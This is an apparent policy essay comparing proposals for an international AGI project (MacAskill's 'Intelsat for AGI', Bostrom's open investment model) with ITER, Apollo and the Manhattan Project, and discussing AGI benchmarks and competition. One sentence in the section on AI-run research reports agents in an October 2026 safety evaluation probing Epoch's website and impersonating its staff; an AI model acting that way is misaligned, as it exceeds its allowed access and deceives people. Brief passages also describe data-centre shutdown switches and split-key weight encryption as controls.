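ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a much slower joint project. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to build it in 2006 and hoped to start it in 2016. Under the schedule its managers presented in 2024, research will begin in 2034, and the reactor will first use its intended fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, in 2039. The members originally expected construction to cost about €5 billion. By 2024 the estimate was roughly €20 billion, and the new schedule added about €5 billion.

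Members contribute mostly finished parts instead of money, partly so that their own industries learn the technology. South Korea and Europe both make sections of the reactor's steel vacuum vessel, for example, and Europe and Japan both make its largest magnets. The parts must fit together precisely, but ITER's central managers cannot simply move the work to a better supplier. In 2022 they reported that the edges of some vessel sections were out of shape and that cooling pipes had cracked, and the repairs added to the delay.

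Dividing the work by country explains only part of ITER's trouble. A single supplier could have made the same mistakes, nobody had built a fusion reactor of this size before, and the pandemic caused delays. But the division made problems harder to fix. The Soviet bloc had also divided the work on its Ryad computers among countries, and Poland barely produced its share.

Intelsat had a better rule for sharing work. Members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies offered competitive prices and quality.

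### Votes in Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important suppliers to the chip industry. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI.

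The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, whether or not they joined. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to ownership, but only countries could vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. For these, the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree.

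That second condition matters because the United States could hold more than two-thirds of the votes. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would have 52/77 of those votes, or 67.5%. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out the founders' consent and requires only two-thirds of the "vote share". If this means two-thirds of the votes that countries can cast, the United States could make every major decision by itself, and even amend the treaty.

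The draft also has no clause on leaving. MacAskill relies on physical and technical safeguards to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. He admits that the United States might reject such switches and prefer an arrangement in which each country could destroy only its own chips.

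The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that nobody could use them without two-thirds of the founders. He suggests Shamir's secret sharing as one method. To require six founders out of nine, engineers would choose a random fifth-degree polynomial whose value at zero is the encryption key, and give each founder a different point on its curve. Any six points determine the polynomial and therefore the key, while five reveal nothing about the key.

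This would protect the stored weights well. But the project has to decrypt a model to run it, so a government that seized a working data centre might still be able to copy the model.

### Bostrom's open investment model

Bostrom thinks ordinary company law may be more reliable than a new treaty. In his model, people and governments worldwide could buy shares in one or more AGI companies. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. As shareholders, foreign governments would have votes and receive part of the profits, and rich and powerful people everywhere would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure of the companies.

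He argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. If Americans shared control of such a project equally, the global Gini coefficient for control (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings.

But this comparison assumes that votes are proportional to wealth, and in Bostrom's example some shares have one vote and others have 1,000. If a company's founders held 1% of the shares, with 1,000 votes each, and all other shares had one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative and that control should ideally be widespread, but the model does not guarantee widespread control.

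| | CERN-like laboratory | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds AGI | A joint public laboratory | One secure laboratory, or a small network | Companies under contract | One or more private companies |
| Who decides | Member governments | Member governments, with no voting rule yet | The United States on most matters, with founders' consent for major ones | Shareholders and managers, under the host country's laws |
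| Who benefits | Member countries | All member countries | Investors, plus a share for cooperating countries | Shareholders, and governments through taxes |
| Other private developers | Can continue, unless governments ban them | Can build only less advanced or specialised systems | Need approval for very large training runs | Can continue, unless the host country favours one company |

### Delay and leaks

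MacAskill accepts that an international project might be more bureaucratic than an American one and could fall behind its competitors. He hopes to prevent this with training runs three to ten times as large as anyone else would attempt. If runs grow about fourfold a year, this would give the project a lead of roughly 10 to 20 months. He would use some of that lead to slow down at dangerous moments, and says he would gladly accept earlier AGI in return for more control over its development.

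MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one ten times as large would cost $10 trillion, and he recognises that governments might refuse to pay. The members would also need to agree quickly. Intelsat took two years to set up even though the United States needed little of its partners' technology. The United States now depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips. MacAskill and Hadshar think this gives its allies more bargaining power, which makes a joint project more attractive to Washington but could prolong the negotiations.

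More members would also give spies more places to work. Splitting the encryption key would make stored models harder to steal, but researchers could still share what they had learned when they returned home. Limiting full access to a few countries with experience of sharing secrets would reduce this risk, but it would also leave the other members less able to check what the project was doing.

### Concentrated power

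In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI gains a decisive lead and effectively becomes a world government. He would rather have several democracies in that position than one country or company, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

A coalition could also be harder for outsiders to restrain. A single country might have to share its AI if its chip suppliers threatened to cut it off, but a coalition could include all of those suppliers, as MacAskill acknowledges. His plan therefore depends on the members restraining one another, which is harder with the American majority that makes the plan attractive to the US government.

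Like Intelsat, the project would begin under interim terms, and members would negotiate permanent ones within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In 1964 the Europeans could accept American control for a few years because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. If AGI made the United States much stronger than its partners, a promise to renegotiate would be worth much less.

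### States left outside

Countries outside the project might try to sabotage it, just as they might sabotage a national project, so MacAskill wants to give them a reason to cooperate. If they stopped training frontier models, they would receive limited access to the project's AI, permission to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10% share. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

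The share would be small. Half of the 10% would go to countries equally and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, India, with about a sixth of the world's people, would receive less than 1% of the project. MacAskill calls the restricted membership unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any real influence over AGI.

China could join, but not as a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse to allow that. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Bostrom would instead let China buy shares, but he does not expect this to make it give up its own AGI projects. If the Chinese government feared American control of AGI, it would probably also distrust a project in which the United States held 52% of the shares.

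### MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible way to govern the arrival of superintelligence. He mainly worries that such a project would be very unusual, might make worse decisions than well-regulated companies, and could concentrate power.

He has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems' improvements to their own software will speed up progress only modestly, which would make a monopoly on AGI less urgent. He also thinks it more likely that companies will learn to make AI behave as intended because their customers demand it.

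MacAskill does not currently plan to continue this work. He published it partly because a crisis could suddenly make governments want an international project, and he thinks they would then need a detailed design.

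## Whether AGI development meets the conditions for a concentrated project

Governments that turned to a single AGI project in a crisis would have little time to consider whether AGI development suits that approach. The histories of the bomb, the Moon landing and Soviet computing suggest four questions they should ask: Could anyone tell that the project had succeeded? Do engineers know the main methods? Can one buyer judge the result? How much would the field lose without rivals? AI systems that do research raise a further question that none of those projects faced.

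### Checking whether a system is AGI

When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, agreed (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). But days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

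The most disputed evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts an AI system into simple, unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to work out both the rules and the aim. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is the human's number of moves divided by the AI's, squared and capped at 100%. If the human needs 10 moves and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. The human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would score below 100% too.

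ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember. The standard one lets every model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves Astra's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run:

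| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers turned its reasoning effort off. Memory therefore made much more difference than extra reasoning.

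There are reasonable arguments for both scores. People remember what they have just tried, so a test that makes a model forget its reasoning may understate what it can do in ordinary use. But engineers can build their own knowledge of a test into the software around a model, which is a reason to use the standard harness. With a handmade harness, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a game the engineers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

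The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had already proposed in July to allow general settings that every customer can use, but not software made for the benchmark. That dispute began when OpenAI raised an older model's score from 7.8% to 38.3% by letting the model keep its reasoning and condense old material. Many reports of Astra's launch then compared its 99.9% with the older model's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

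Even the higher score would not settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has this ability. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's reason is that the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company has a benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that it published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a set of office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Astra's successor, GPT-6.2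 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

A government that wrote its own test could set the harness, the budget and the pass mark, and use something like Epoch's employee standard instead of games. But a government that had chosen ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%, could have declared its goal met six months later with a model that still fell short at office work.

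### Automated AI research as a narrower goal

A government could aim instead for a system that does AI research without human help. This would be easier to test in some ways. For example, engineers could ask the system to find a way to reach a fixed level of performance with half the computing power, then train a model by that method to see whether it worked. A government that wanted a lead over its rivals might also care more about this ability than about AGI in general, because it would speed up the rest of its AI work.

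Companies have started to claim partial success. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards Astra as the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had wanted. OpenAI uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own measurements, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The final result alone would be a poor test, so a project would also have to record how much help the system received.

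A measurable target can also be a poor guide to general ability. Developers can train a model on any task whose answers a computer can check, so the model may become very good at those tasks without improving as much elsewhere. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, suspects that Astra is best in such areas and will have many problems with open-ended work. A system might halve the cost of training and still be poor at choosing which research questions matter. Apollo did not have this problem because NASA wanted the Moon landing itself, whereas a benchmark score matters only as evidence of broader ability.

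### Whether developers know the method

Some people think developers can reach AGI by training larger models on more chips with roughly their current methods. Others think it will take ideas that nobody has had yet, or that few people are pursuing.

Recent progress gives the first view a good deal of support. Astra's score on ARC Prize's standard harness was more than 60 points above the best score in March, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of this gain came from more computing power. Methods seem to matter too. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. So a new method was probably responsible for much of the acceleration,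 although it came from a company that was already training very large models.

Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. He felt vindicated when ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in its own shorthand. However, he says little is known about how Astra works. If its engineers designed this ability, it supports his view that the field needed a different approach. If the ability emerged from ordinary training on a larger scale, it is better evidence for his opponents.

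If more computing power is enough to reach AGI, rival teams mostly duplicate one another's work, and merging them would allow larger training runs. If AGI needs new ideas, a merger is riskier, because the managers of a single project might reject the idea that works. Chessen and Martell say that private investment is heavily biased towards one family of methods and that China might succeed with another, so they want public money to support the alternatives. Government funding could add variety to the field, but it would do this best by adding to private investment and leaving companies free to make their own choices.

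Developers also can't rely on more chips indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. A merged national project that took over most of the available chips would reach this limit much sooner. It would then depend more on new ideas, but the merger would have just reduced the number of independent teams looking for them.

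### One customer or many

For some uses of AI, the government could be a good single customer, because a military or intelligence agency could specify what it wanted and test whether it worked, much as the Air Force did with its early computers. Hacking is one example. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended computer systems and write programs that exploit them. During testing it found two such flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. OpenAI gives only a small group of vetted users access to Astra's most dangerous abilities.

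But the same model also does ordinary work. OpenAI advertises Astra for filling in forms, updating customer records, organising calendars and checking websites. Epoch reports that language models gained hundreds of millions of users soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when demand was growing fastest for coding and for systems that carry out whole tasks.

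These users want different things. Latent Space's writers tried Astra on every practical task they could think of and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. Epoch's staff tested its successor on their own work and found it below the standard of an employee. Both could be right about their own tasks. A project that answered only to the government would get less of this feedback, as Soviet computer makers did when their customers had no other supplier.

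A single project could still sell to the public. The danger would then be a lack of competing suppliers, although some customers could use foreign or freely available models. Chessen and Martell also stress that a country gains more from using a technology widely than from inventing it. They suggest local services to help small businesses adopt AI, modelled on the offices that advise American farmers. These services would need affordable and reliable models, but the number of companies developing them would not matter to a small business.

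### How close competition keeps the field

The lead in AI has changed often since early 2024. GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and new leaders stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents this as a sign of much fiercer competition, with faster but smaller improvements from one leader to the next.

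These are changes of leading model, and some were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini, so the company led for 194 days in a row. It also led for about seven months in 2025 with four successive models, from o3 in April until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 Pro in November. Some leads were very narrow. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

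Even so, no company pulled far ahead, and models that anyone can download were not far behind. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model from April 2026, scored slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had five months earlier. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about seven months behind by the same comparison. Epoch AI finds that the best open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. A merged American project would therefore probably still have competitors close behind, unless the US government could also slow them.

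Rivalry could explain much of this progress. A company that expects to lose its lead within weeks has a strong reason to keep improving its models, and customers can move to whichever model suits them. GPT-4's long period in the lead fits this explanation, because OpenAI released nothing better by Epoch's measure until Anthropic had overtaken it.

But other explanations fit too. All the companies gained access to more and better chips, so they might have improved quickly even without competing. The faster turnover after 2024 also coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Frequent changes in the lead also don't necessarily mean faster progress. A company that divides one large improvement into three releases can add three leaders to Epoch's list without making AI any more capable by the end of the year. Measuring the effect of rivalry would require knowing how fast a single project with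 the same chips and researchers would have moved.

China's lag behind the United States in AI is weak evidence about the effects of central control. According to Epoch AI, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. But China also has several competing developers, and it has had less access to advanced chips.

Competition may also weaken without a government merger. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than the industry as a whole, and their growing revenue lets them buy more. If smaller developers can no longer afford to keep up, the alternative to a national project will be competition among only two or three companies.

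### Research done by AI

Past large projects needed many people, and coordinating them took a lot of work. Brooks found at IBM that adding programmers to a late project can delay it further, partly because newcomers have to learn the work and everyone has more colleagues to consult. AI systems that do research could reduce this work, because a project could start a thousand copies of one model with the same training and notes. It could also try many more ideas at once and drop the bad ones early, since the copies would have no careers that depended on them. That would remove some causes of the soft budget constraint, though human managers could still protect their favourite projects.

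The supply of chips would limit these savings, because testing an idea about AI often means training a model. Epoch estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power in general. If this continues, a project could generate ideas faster than it can test them, and someone will have to choose which to test. A large AI workforce would also need supervision. In October 2026, agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff.

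Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Imagine that AGI requires one particular idea, and that there is a 30% chance that a given company's model would systematically overlook it. If the model does not overlook it, each line of research has a 1% chance of finding it. The table compares one project with three companies whose models have independent blind spots, dividing the same total number of lines equally:

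| Total lines of research | One project succeeds | At least one of three companies succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18% | 19% |
| 600 | 70% | 94% |

With only 30 lines of research, the two arrangements do almost equally well, because both are limited mainly by a shortage of research. With 600, a single project has found nearly everything its model can find, and only a different model would find more. On these assumptions, cheap AI research makes variety more valuable, although it also makes a large project easier to run.

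A single project could train several quite different models, but it would have to avoid committing all its resources to whichever was ahead. Separate companies would not guarantee variety either, since they may train their models on similar data. If the companies' models had most of the same blind spots, the advantage in the second row would largely disappear.

AI might also help managers understand a project too large for any person to follow. Glushkov hoped that computers would do something similar for Soviet planners, but the ministries did not want to share their information. An AGI project's managers could have more success, because much of the work would already be on the project's own computers. They would still need to know whether the AI systems were describing that work accurately.

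### Critics and defenders of the nuclear comparison

Gibbons accepts one part of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when a government uses it, whereas the danger from a released model depends on what many users do with it. She wants the government to have more time to deal with these threats. A national AGI project could give the government more control over releases, but fewer people would make the decision.

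The historian Adam Tooze, writing in the Financial Times in 2026, objects to the White House's comparison of its Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project. He thinks it makes AI policy sound urgent and reassuringly serious, even though the people in charge are very different. Scientists, soldiers and officials ran the bomb project with public money, whereas businessmen with large conflicts of interest lead AI development and depend increasingly on Wall Street for finance. Even when they warn of catastrophe, people suspect them of wanting rules that protect their companies.

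An article in Mint says that the government started the bomb project and understood the science behind it. Officials taking over AI development, however, would know much less than the companies they were directing. They could hire the companies' experts, but would find it hard to judge the experts' advice without outside competitors for comparison.

These criticisms apply to AI development as it is now, so someone who favours a national project could accept all of them. If conflicts of interest are the problem, public ownership might be part of the solution. Tooze's description shows how far the United States would have to change the industry to make the comparison accurate, but it doesn't show whether the country should make those changes.

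Defenders of the comparison usually keep only part of it. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) identifies the project's lessons as talent and steady research funding. Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo as a model and want a large public programme for research, safety, data and energy. Martin and Halina point out that the bomb project's concentration of talent was unusual. Many of Europe's best physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and the war made it possible to direct them towards one goal. AI researchers work for competing employers, and many would refuse to move to a remote government laboratory.

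Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. Private companies built it piece by piece, people disagreed about who should control it, and it needed public regulation before it could work on a large scale. Governments could follow that example and adopt most of what Chessen and Martell recommend without putting AGI development under a single authority.
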